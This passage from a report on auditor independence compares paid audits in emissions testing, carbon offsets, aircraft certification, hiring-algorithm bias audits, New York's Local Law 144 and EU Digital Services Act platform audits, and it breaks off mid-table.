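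Areas with many garages might have had higher pass rates for reasons other than cheating, so the researchers looked for signs of manipulation. Some facilities tested only their owner's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, which were easier to cheat on. A mechanic can wipe a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets several internal monitors, and a car with too many reset cannot pass. The rules allowed two reset monitors on these older cars and only one on newer cars.

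Newly opened garages responded more strongly to nearby competition than established ones did. Competition had almost no effect on the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Together, these patterns make deliberate leniency the most plausible explanation, although the study did not retest any cars.

Drivers paid for the tests everywhere, so the study measures the effect of competition, not payment. It supports the prediction from Bolton and colleagues' model that more choice of auditors can make certification worse. The average effect of one extra competitor was small, but Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates that testers fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Even a garage with no close rival may pass failing cars to keep its customers.

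### Where reputation seems to hold

Financial auditing provides weaker evidence that a client's money buys leniency. Reynolds and Francis found that audit offices were stricter with their larger clients. The effect of non-audit fees, which accounting firms earn by selling tax advice, consulting and other services to companies they audit, has long been disputed. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of research on several kinds of auditor, lists the chance to sell other services among the conditions associated with leniency, but the findings for company accounts conflict.

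*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services from their auditor showed more signs of managing their reported profits. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) took better account of the companies' financial performance and found no systematic evidence of harm. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found that companies that bought more tax services from their auditor were less likely to have to correct their accounts later, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business.

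Non-audit fees are an imperfect test of whether who commissions an audit affects what it finds, because the client chose and paid the auditor in every case, as in Reynolds and Francis's study.

Reputation can also reward strict auditing without a regulator. *Is Mandated Independence Necessary for Audit Quality?* (Jamal and Sunder, 2011) studied the grading of baseball cards. Collectors pay specialist companies to authenticate a card and judge its condition, and a high grade can multiply its price. No law requires the graders to be independent, and some sell other services to collectors. Jamal and Sunder nevertheless found that strict graders could prosper, because buyers paid more for cards those companies had graded.

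Reputation works in the card market partly because buyers know the main graders and see the same cards trade repeatedly. They can examine a card themselves or send it to another company, so a lenient grader soon becomes known as one. The owner wants to sell the card and has little use for a grade that buyers distrust. But an owner who, like a New York driver, needs only a certificate for a regulator has no reason to pay more for a strict examiner.

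### A regulator that relied on the manufacturer

A public commissioner can also lose control of an examination. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. The FAA lacks the staff to check every part of a design, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees answer to the FAA for their findings, but the manufacturer pays them and manages their careers.

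Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process and entered service in 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of safety problems and did not pass them on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical specialists. These cases resemble the coalition between supervisor and agent in Tirole's model.

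The problem involved deception as well as capture. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The agency had the legal power to demand the information but did not know what information it lacked. Because it relied on Boeing for expertise, it was easier to deceive.

A single failure cannot show how often this kind of delegation goes wrong. The FAA had used manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became much safer. But the case does show that having a public body commission an audit does little to make it independent if the auditee's employees do the examining.

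### Carbon offsets

Auditors of carbon offsets face a harder measurement problem than any of the examiners described so far. A carbon credit stands for one tonne of greenhouse gas that a project, such as protecting a forest, is supposed to have removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. The project's developer chooses and pays an auditor to check the claim, and a registry then issues credits for sale. The auditor has to judge what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe.

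*Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) reviewed 95 projects on Verra, the largest voluntary registry. Giles and Coglianese chose projects that the registry or peer-reviewed research had already found to have claimed far too many credits. Of the 33 auditors that Verra recognised at the end of 2024, 21 had audited at least one of these projects. One auditor accepted a fire-risk rating of zero for a forest project after seeing unattended fires across the site. Giles and Coglianese concluded that the way auditors are selected and paid was more at fault than individual firms. They noted that most registries also earn their income from issuing credits.

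The registry, Verra, objected in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers had picked projects they knew to be bad from its 2,485 projects. It said that four auditors had handled most of the project validations with identified problems, and that it had suspended four auditors over rice-growing projects. It attributed other cases to alleged fraud by developers or to calculation methods it has since replaced. Carbon Pulse reported in *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) that an auditors' trade body also rejected the study.

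The objection about selection is strong. If 4% of projects were bad and were distributed among auditors at random, an auditor that had reviewed 50 projects would have an 87% chance of having approved at least one bad project. The count of 21 auditors out of 33 is therefore weak evidence that auditors were lenient. The 4% figure is not a reliable failure rate either, because nobody had examined all the other projects as closely. Giles and Coglianese cite research suggesting that more than 80% of issued credits may not reflect real reductions, though Verra disputes some of the research on forests.

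The study also has no comparison group, because developers chose and paid the auditors of all 95 projects. It shows that these audits failed to stop a number of inflated claims, but it cannot show whether auditors paid by someone else would have stopped more. Some of the errors came from the registry's own methods, which an independent auditor would also have had to apply.

The two sides also disagree about whether the Gujarat reforms would work for carbon offset audits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) recommends assigning auditors independently, for example at random from a qualified pool. Verra replies that projects differ so much that developers and auditors must negotiate the cost of each audit. A flat fee was feasible in Gujarat because every auditor had to take a similar set of readings.

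### What carries over to AI

The pressure on an auditor depends little on what it examines. An AI auditor that wants a client's next contract is in much the same position as a pollution auditor in Gujarat or a garage in New York. The Gujarat firms that worked under both systems are especially relevant because they became more candid when the terms of their work changed. The experiment also gives reason to doubt safeguards such as certificates and limits on an auditor's tenure if nobody checks the work.

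The size of these effects does not carry over to AI audits. In Gujarat the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a second team could return to the same chimney with the same instruments, usually within a couple of weeks. Few AI audits have such an agreed standard. One auditor might test a chatbot with 1,000 questions and judge 2% of the answers harmful, while another uses different questions and finds 6%. Either could be wrong, or both could be right about the questions they asked. Paying auditors for how closely they match a back-check would then reward agreement with the second auditor, whose choices might be no better.

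Some parts of an AI audit allow a true back-check. A second auditor with the same records and formula can recalculate how often a hiring tool selected men and women. It can also rerun a fixed set of test questions on a language model, repeating them enough times to account for varying answers. The company would have to preserve the version that the first auditor examined, since an update could change the result. The second auditor would also need to confirm that customers use that version. Regulators of vehicle emissions tests have a similar problem with mechanics who test a clean car in place of a dirty one.

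In the Gujarat experiment, regulations fixed which pollutants auditors measured and the form of the report, so a plant could influence the readings but not the choice of what to measure. The experiment therefore also provides almost no evidence about how clients influence an audit's scope. A company that commissions an AI audit can often choose what the auditor examines, and repeating the auditor's measurements would not reveal what the audit left out.

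Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all with certified teams. Far fewer organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work.

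The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution under a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Many AI audits go only to the company that ordered them, so a candid report may have no effect unless the company chooses to act on it. Proposals to copy the Gujarat reforms for AI therefore need an authority that receives the reports and can penalise what they reveal. They also need to specify which findings a second auditor could check. Judging broadly whether an AI system is fair or safe is more like auditing carbon offsets than measuring smokestack emissions, because the auditor must rely on assumptions that no instrument can confirm.

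## Audits that companies buy voluntarily

A company that buys an AI audit voluntarily can decide whether to have one, which product to submit, which question to ask, what data to hand over and who may read the report. The company makes these decisions before any testing begins, and they limit what even an honest auditor can find.

### Why companies decline

Many companies consider hiring an auditor but decide against it. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, Cathy O'Neil of the audit consultancy ORCAA says the most common reason she doesn't get a job is that companies' lawyers worry about discovering a problem the company cannot fix. The lawyers tell her that the company would then have "lost plausible deniability", and that "we don't want to be the next cigarette company".

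A company that has never tested its hiring tool for bias can say it knew of none. If an audit finds bias, a rejected applicant's lawyers may try to obtain the report and use it to argue that the company knew and kept using the tool. The tobacco industry's internal research on smoking later became evidence against it in court.

The risk of bad publicity also deters companies from commissioning audits. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave an example in a Fast Company article that Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Amazon found that a hiring algorithm it had built was biased against women, and scrapped it. Reporters later uncovered the story. People remember the sexist algorithm but may forget that Amazon caught the problem itself. Engler suggested that Amazon's reputation might have been no worse if it had never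 checked the algorithm for bias.

If these fears are common, the companies that commission audits will tend to be those that expect a good result or think they can fix any problems the audit finds. Few of their reports become public because, The Markup found, nondisclosure agreements almost always cover them. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the audit firm Parity, said she had turned down work when companies demanded to review an audit before its release. A favourable published audit is therefore poor evidence about unaudited tools.

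### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview and score job applicants. Its chief executive said in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) that about 20% of customers used the automated scoring. A privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission because some of the scoring used applicants' facial movements.

ORCAA audited one HireVue product in April and May 2020 and described the work in an eight-page report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). The product was a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, including students. Applicants answered questions on a webcam and played psychometric games, and algorithms scored them on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. In the case ORCAA examined, the highest scorers went on to an interview, the lowest were rejected, and a person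 reviewed the rest.

ORCAA began with HireVue's documents, then asked people with a stake in the system how it could fail. These people included HireVue staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical job seekers. ORCAA and HireVue discussed which concerns mattered most, and HireVue planned steps to deal with them.

The process uncovered at least one problem that a check of the final scores could have missed. HireVue's software referred about 5% of video answers to a person for scoring because they seemed to contain too little material for the algorithm. Analysis prompted by the audit found that the referral rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority applicants more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue started scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA gave no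 figures on whether the applicants then did better or worse.

ORCAA's audit did not cover HireVue's custom assessments, which predict results such as an employee's sales or length of service. It checked whether the algorithm's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but not whether high scorers turned out to be good employees. HireVue hired another firm, Landers Workforce Science, to assess validity, according to HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022).

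ORCAA did not run its own tests on HireVue's data or models, as Engler pointed out in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. It also relied on HireVue's account of the remedies. Its report lists 20 steps. HireVue had started or finished six before the audit and had completed four since, and the other ten were in progress or planned.

HireVue (2021) announced the results in a January press release, quoting ORCAA's conclusion that the "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In the next sentence, HireVue called the early-career assessment "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

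The same press release announced that HireVue had removed facial analysis from new assessments, a decision it had made before the audit. Existing assessments could keep the feature until their annual review. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that ORCAA had cleared all of HireVue's software, including the facial analysis that had attracted the complaints.

Anyone who wanted to compare the press release with the report had to accept legal terms first. Engler said he had to agree not to share the document in any way, so he could not quote the passages that supported his criticism. He accused HireVue of misrepresenting a narrow audit and of being more interested in good press than in honest self-examination.

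HireVue's chief executive rejected the charge of misrepresentation in an interview with VentureBeat. The company told The Markup that it had made the report available and that its press release had specified the scenario. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said HireVue had been open to any type of audit and had not limited ORCAA's access. She said ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case.

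The report contains no proposal for broader examinations, although Engler wrote that it made clear ORCAA had proposed them. ORCAA did write that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case, because difficult examples are more instructive. O'Neil declined to comment to Engler or The Markup, so her account of the negotiations is missing. There is good evidence that HireVue described the audit too broadly, but little evidence that HireVue forced ORCAA to narrow its scope.

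### pymetrics and Northeastern University

The "third-party audit" of pymetrics, which drew the open letter about its funding and co-authors, went much deeper into the software. In the company's screening product, applicants play 12 games, and a model compares their play with that of the employer's best current staff. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) examined the company's promise that every model it released complied with the four-fifths rule.

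American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to spot possible discrimination. The group with the lowest pass rate should pass at least 80% as often as the group with the highest. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women should.

The company paid $104,465 under a contract with Northeastern University, where the auditors worked. Several terms protected their independence:

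- The university had final control over the content of its reports, and pymetrics could not edit them or limit their circulation, except to protect proprietary information.
- The company saw any proposed publication 30 days in advance. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have the fixes described in the publication.
- It could delay publication by up to another 30 days to file a patent application.
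- It could distribute the final report, but only whole and unedited.

The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, also agreed not to work for a competitor of pymetrics. He published the contract, budget and final report online in *Algorithm Audits*, with one section of the report redacted at the company's request.

Wilson and colleagues considered working for free, but worried that this would set a precedent only well-funded auditors could follow. They accepted a grant to the university instead, and wrote that all the money arrived before they delivered their findings. The contract did not guarantee that order, because the final third of the fee was due within 30 days after the project's completion date, and the two sides had planned to discuss the main findings once the research was over.

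The auditors received the source code and eight of the digital notebooks in which pymetrics staff build models. One notebook was blank and seven came from completed client projects, including five that pymetrics had picked at random from the previous six months. The auditors received the full data for one project. They also watched an employee build and release a model, to confirm that the company used the code they had seen.

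They asked five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Did the models use race or gender as an input?
- Could a client's corrupted or biased data get a discriminatory model past the checks?
- Did the company have safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
- Could its methods of cleaning the data make the bias test misleading?

The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run, but the company knew part of the plan because the contract provided for experiments with artificial training data, such as a sample of only white men.

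The code applied the rule correctly and did not use demographic data to train the models. The auditors also failed to trick it into approving a biased model. But they found that the software did not stop an employee from releasing a model without checking it for bias. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

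Applicants from different groups also left different amounts of data missing, and pymetrics' method of filling the gaps could have affected those groups unequally. When the auditors tried other methods, the model they tested still complied at the pass marks pymetrics used. They could not establish whether the people in the company's bias-testing data resembled its clients' actual applicants. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to these limits.

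Before the audit began, the auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and gender. A model can satisfy the rule for race and gender separately and still treat a combination of them badly. In a hypothetical example with four groups of equal size, the pass rate is 60% for white men and Black women but 40% for white women and Black men. Men, women, white applicants and Black applicants each have an overall pass rate of 50%, but white women pass only two-thirds as often as white men.

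According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in examining such combinations, but it could face a legal challenge if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard beyond what the regulations required. The exclusion therefore had a reason other than hiding bias, but applicants still could not learn from the audit whether the model was fair to people in those combined groups.

The more serious objection is that the audit did not examine whether the games predict job performance. Selecting applicants by lottery would satisfy the four-fifths rule, apart from chance variation, but would not help an employer identify who could do the job. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, argue that audits of hiring tools should identify the assumptions used to justify the tools, and that developers often confine audits to a narrow set of concerns chosen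 in advance. Wilson told HR Brew that he was not a cognitive scientist and did not feel qualified to judge the games. The company's chief executive said a validation study was under review for publication.

Engler thought it relevant that academics with other sources of income had done the more thorough audit, while a firm that depended on client fees had done the more limited one. Two cases are too few to show that money made the difference. ORCAA's method also relied by design on interviews, which can reveal problems that code does not, such as applicants who abandon the games or cannot use them.

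### Two kinds of publication at Facebook

A client can also commission a wide-ranging audit and then withhold it from readers. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned two large reviews of its effects on people's rights and treated the reports very differently.

Facebook's civil rights audit began in May 2018 at the urging of civil rights groups and members of Congress. Laura Murphy, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office, led it with Megan Cacace of the law firm Relman Colfax. It covered subjects including voter suppression, hate speech, advertising and algorithmic bias, but only in the United States and only on the main Facebook app. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) reports that the company had not committed to publishing the results when the work started. The company changed its position under pressure from campaigners, and three reports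 came out between December 2018 and July 2020.

In their final report, the auditors credited Facebook with improvements, including a wider ban on voter suppression. But they called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal" and described some of its recent decisions as serious setbacks for civil rights. They objected in particular to its decision in May 2020 to leave up three posts by President Trump. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, acknowledged in *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020) that the auditors had been extremely candid, and said the company would not make every change they wanted.

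Facebook paid for the audit, but that did not prevent a harsh report. Murphy and Cacace had interviewed more than 100 civil rights organisations, many of which would read the report and could judge whether it reflected their concerns. The auditors may have cared more about their standing with those groups than about another contract with Facebook, as one would expect from the reputation argument.

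Meta hired the law firm Foley Hoag in late 2019 to study human rights risks in India, according to the digital rights group Access Now. The firm interviewed 40 campaigners, academics and journalists. More than 20 organisations later joined former Facebook employees in demanding the results, as WBCSD reported in *Facebook stalling report on human rights impact in India, allege whistleblowers*.

In July 2022 Meta released its own four-page summary of Foley Hoag's human rights study on India. The summary mentioned that Foley Hoag had made recommendations but did not disclose them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook accused of whitewashing long-awaited human rights report on India*. Engadget's *Meta's first human rights report defends the company's misinformation strategy* noted that the study had not examined allegations of bias in content moderation. Meta told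 Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish anything further, according to the group's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022).

Outsiders cannot tell whether Foley Hoag was as blunt as Murphy and Cacace, because Meta controlled publication. They also cannot check whether Meta followed the advice. The two reviews differed in country, subject and political setting, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of publication. But they show that the same company can allow one damning report to be published and withhold the full findings of another review.

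### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu use the term "audit-washing" in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). The term, modeled on "greenwashing", means using an inadequate audit to claim credit for good conduct without doing the work it requires. They warn that such an audit can give false assurance and even help excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent.

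Their main case study is Facebook's civil rights audit. They accept that the auditors were independent and critical, but object that the audit followed no set standards and that Facebook was not obliged to act on it. This stretches the term to cover a candid audit with weak follow-through, which is a different problem from a misleading report and needs a different remedy.

None of the four cases provides good evidence of a false finding. At pymetrics, the auditors checked the code and gave a well-supported answer to a narrow question. In the civil rights audit, the auditors published conclusions that embarrassed the client. Foley Hoag's conclusions about India are mostly unknown, so outsiders can't judge whether they are true.

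HireVue is the hardest case to classify. ORCAA wrote that the company "ensures that every assessment complies" with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age, a strong claim from an auditor that had not run its own tests. No evidence has emerged that the claim was wrong, but no second auditor has published a check of it. The clearer fault is that HireVue presented one assessment as representative when ORCAA had said it might not be.

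In these examples, readers were more at risk of misunderstanding what the audit had tested than of being given a false result. An employer might take "passed a bias audit" to mean that a tool is fair to everyone and picks good staff, when the auditors had tested only whether it complied with one rule. More honest auditors would not solve this. A summary of the audit's exclusions beside the verdict would help, as would a ban on quoting the verdict without them.

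The four cases cannot show how common false findings are. They are well known partly because the clients published something or campaigners demanded that they do, and an auditor who had covered up a fault would be unlikely to publish the evidence.

### What a willing client makes possible

The best argument for voluntary audits is that they give auditors access that outsiders lack. An outsider who sent artificial applicants through the pymetrics games might have measured their pass rates, but could not have seen the release checklist or tried to corrupt the training data. Facebook gave Murphy and Cacace a full-time support team of three and part-time help from more than 15 other employees. Frontier AI developers also grant outside testers special access by agreement.

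A willing client can also fix faults before they do more harm. HireVue changed how it handled short answers, made its models less sensitive to which synonyms applicants used, and gave applicants clearer instructions. These changes can help applicants even if the public never sees the audit, and HireVue might have made them later or not at all without a voluntary audit. Despite his criticism, Engler accepted that the process could have helped HireVue improve.

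An audit contract can protect a company's source code and data and still leave the auditors free to publish unfavourable conclusions, as the pymetrics contract did. The 30-day notice gave the company time to fix a fault but no power to block publication. Other clients could accept similar terms, but before laws began to require audits of hiring tools, a company that disliked the terms could choose not to be audited.

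Voluntary audits work best for faults that the client can fix without serious harm to its business. Rewording instructions is easy, but a finding that the games do not predict job performance would threaten the product. The lawyers O'Neil described feared problems of that kind, and a company that suspects one has the most reason to have the auditor study a different question, or not to hire an auditor.

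## Audits the law requires but the audited company buys

Two legal requirements for audits have now produced published results. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software used in hiring and promotion, and Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Both take away a company's choice of whether to be audited, but the company or its supplier still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

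### New York City's law on hiring tools

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

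The department's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. They exclude anyone who has helped use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor, or a material financial interest in either. The audit fee does not count as such an interest, so a firm that earns most of its income from one vendor can still qualify.

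The law requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The pymetrics audit had left out the combinations. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 800 women and passes 300 men and 168 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70.

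That ratio would fail the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 can post it and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the ratio in a discrimination case. The law doesn't require a test for bias by age or disability, or evidence that the tool picks good employees.

Many tools produce a score instead of a pass or fail. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone assessed. This can hide the differences that matter most to applicants. Suppose a tool assesses equal numbers of men and women, and 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 5%, and that includes 7% of the men and 3% of the women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

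Pooled data can have a similar effect. A vendor may commission one audit for many clients, and an employer that already uses the tool may rely on that audit if it contributed its own data. Suppose ten employers of equal size pool their records. Nine select 30% of men and 30% of women, and the tenth selects 30% of men and 12% of women. An applicant to the tenth employer would see only the pooled ratio of women's to men's selection rates, which is 0.94, while that employer's own ratio is 0.40.

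### Missing audits in New York

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of this information reaches job seekers. For the study, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, about 5%, and notices about hiring tools from 13.

Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, so those figures do not show that the other employers broke it. The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. A tool whose score is one of three equally weighted criteria falls outside the rules. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one in a way the rules don't cover, or is ignoring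 the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. They suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too. An employer that receives a bad result can stop using the tool, or decide with its lawyers that the law doesn't cover the tool because recruiters also use their own judgement. Because the law requires employers to post their most recent audit, an employer could also hire another auditor in the hope of a better result.

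Suppose 100 employers use tools that the law covers, and audits would find a ratio below 0.8 for half of them. If 40 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, but only five of the 50 with bad results do, 40 of the 45 public audits (89%) will show a ratio of at least 0.8. The public would then greatly overestimate how many tools meet the four-fifths rule, even if every auditor reported honestly to its client.

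For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked within the New York system. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the study identified four roles that auditors played. The law required the audit but gave auditors no right of access to data, so they struggled to get it from employers and vendors. The study also concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but the accounts are consistent with the small number of audits that the students found.

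In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who heads the state's public audit office, published a review of how the city department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools during the review period. An applicant who doesn't know that a tool has scored them has little reason to complain. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

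The Comptroller's auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had already examined. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. The department had not established that the law covered each company's tool, so some of these may not have been violations. But the gap shows that the low number of known violations was weak evidence of how many there were.

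### The audit duty in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act governs how online services handle matters such as illegal content, advertising and the safety of children. Its strictest duties, including audits, apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services by name, so a platform cannot avoid an audit by reading the definition narrowly, as an employer in New York can.

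Article 37 requires providers to pay for an audit of each designated service at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the next 12. It may not audit the same provider for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the platform itself checks whether a prospective auditor meets the conditions, then signs a contract that lists the duties to be audited. The auditor must attach that contract to its report. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, staff and premises, and may not influence the methods or conclusions. These access rights go well beyond any in New York's law.

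The ban on other services does not rule out a firm that audits the provider's financial accounts. The accountancy firm EY audits the accounts of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and also carried out the first audits of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube under the Act. In the simple model, V for such a firm includes the fees for a large financial audit and for the platform audit.

For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

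- positive, if the platform complied;
- positive with comments, if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the platform's own benchmarks;
- negative, if it did not comply.

An auditor that cannot gather enough evidence for a conclusion must explain why. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which must be negative if any conclusion is negative.

If the overall opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to adopt an audit implementation report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not and what it will do instead. The platform must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information. Local Law 144 has no comparable duty to respond.

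### Why nearly every platform fails overall

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest count of results. It covers every audit published in the 2025 round and compares them with those from the first round.

| Result | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
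| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive audit opinion, and only Snapchat received one that was positive with comments. The marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, also designated services, had not published an audit by December 2025.

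A platform can meet most of its duties and still receive a negative overall opinion, because one failure is enough. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit of the social network formerly called Twitter, covered 75 requirements. If a platform had a 6% chance of failing each of 75 requirements, and the failures were independent, it would have about a 1% chance of passing them all (0.94^75). Even with a 1% chance of failing each one, more than half of platforms would receive a negative overall opinion. In practice, failures cluster on particular platforms, so a few more pass than this calculation suggests.

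A negative overall opinion is therefore very little help to a reader, because a platform can receive one for sending some notices late or for neglecting serious risks to children. The conclusions on single duties are more informative, but they are weaker evidence of progress than KPMG's phrase "steady improvement" implies. The three percentages for each year add up to 100, so they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The 2025 figures also include four services audited for the first time, and the platform X had changed to an auditor that gave it no negative conclusions.

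KPMG has an interest in these figures because it sells audits under the Act and its count includes its own work. Anyone can check the totals against the published reports, so the conflict matters more for how KPMG interprets the numbers. KPMG is also somewhat critical of the industry, saying that inconsistent testing limits what readers can conclude.

The 2026 round was still coming out at the start of December. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the consultancy FTI Consulting had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its users, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites.

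The system will soon cover a general-purpose AI product. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. Under the Commission's rules, the first audit period begins four months after designation and the auditor must finish within a year of that start, so OpenAI's first audit should be complete by about the end of 2027.

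### Whose standard the auditors used

Three of the Big Four accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. They approached them much as they would financial audits, which mainly check whether an organisation has suitable controls and follows them. This works well for some duties, such as publishing a report on time, but less well for Articles 34 and 35 of the Act, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including threats to fundamental rights, elections and public health.

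Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, examined most of the first reports and found that auditors rarely explained what the law required. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of each duty as its standard and added Meta's own definitions of vague words where they existed. Under the contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case where EY told Meta that its interpretation was inadequate.

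An audit's findings can depend on how the law's terms are defined. The Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's threshold was seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. A user could therefore break the law six times a year without triggering the suspension, and an auditor who accepted that threshold could still find Facebook compliant.

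The Commission's rules encourage this by having auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform supplies. If the platform meets its benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Holznagel reads the rules more strictly, arguing that the auditor has to assess compliance with the Act itself and cannot let the client decide what the Act means. His reading fits the purpose of an audit better, but the wording lets a cautious firm easily avoid a dispute over the Act's meaning by using the platform's benchmarks.

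Auditors showed the same caution when they reviewed risk assessments. Platforms must assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before launching it. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* identifies at least three audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, that recommended clearer policies on when to do this. None of the three named a feature that should have been assessed but wasn't. A company could follow these recommendations and improve its paperwork without changing what it releases.

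### Different tests for the same duty

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how the first auditors of four social media services tested three duties that involve algorithms. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
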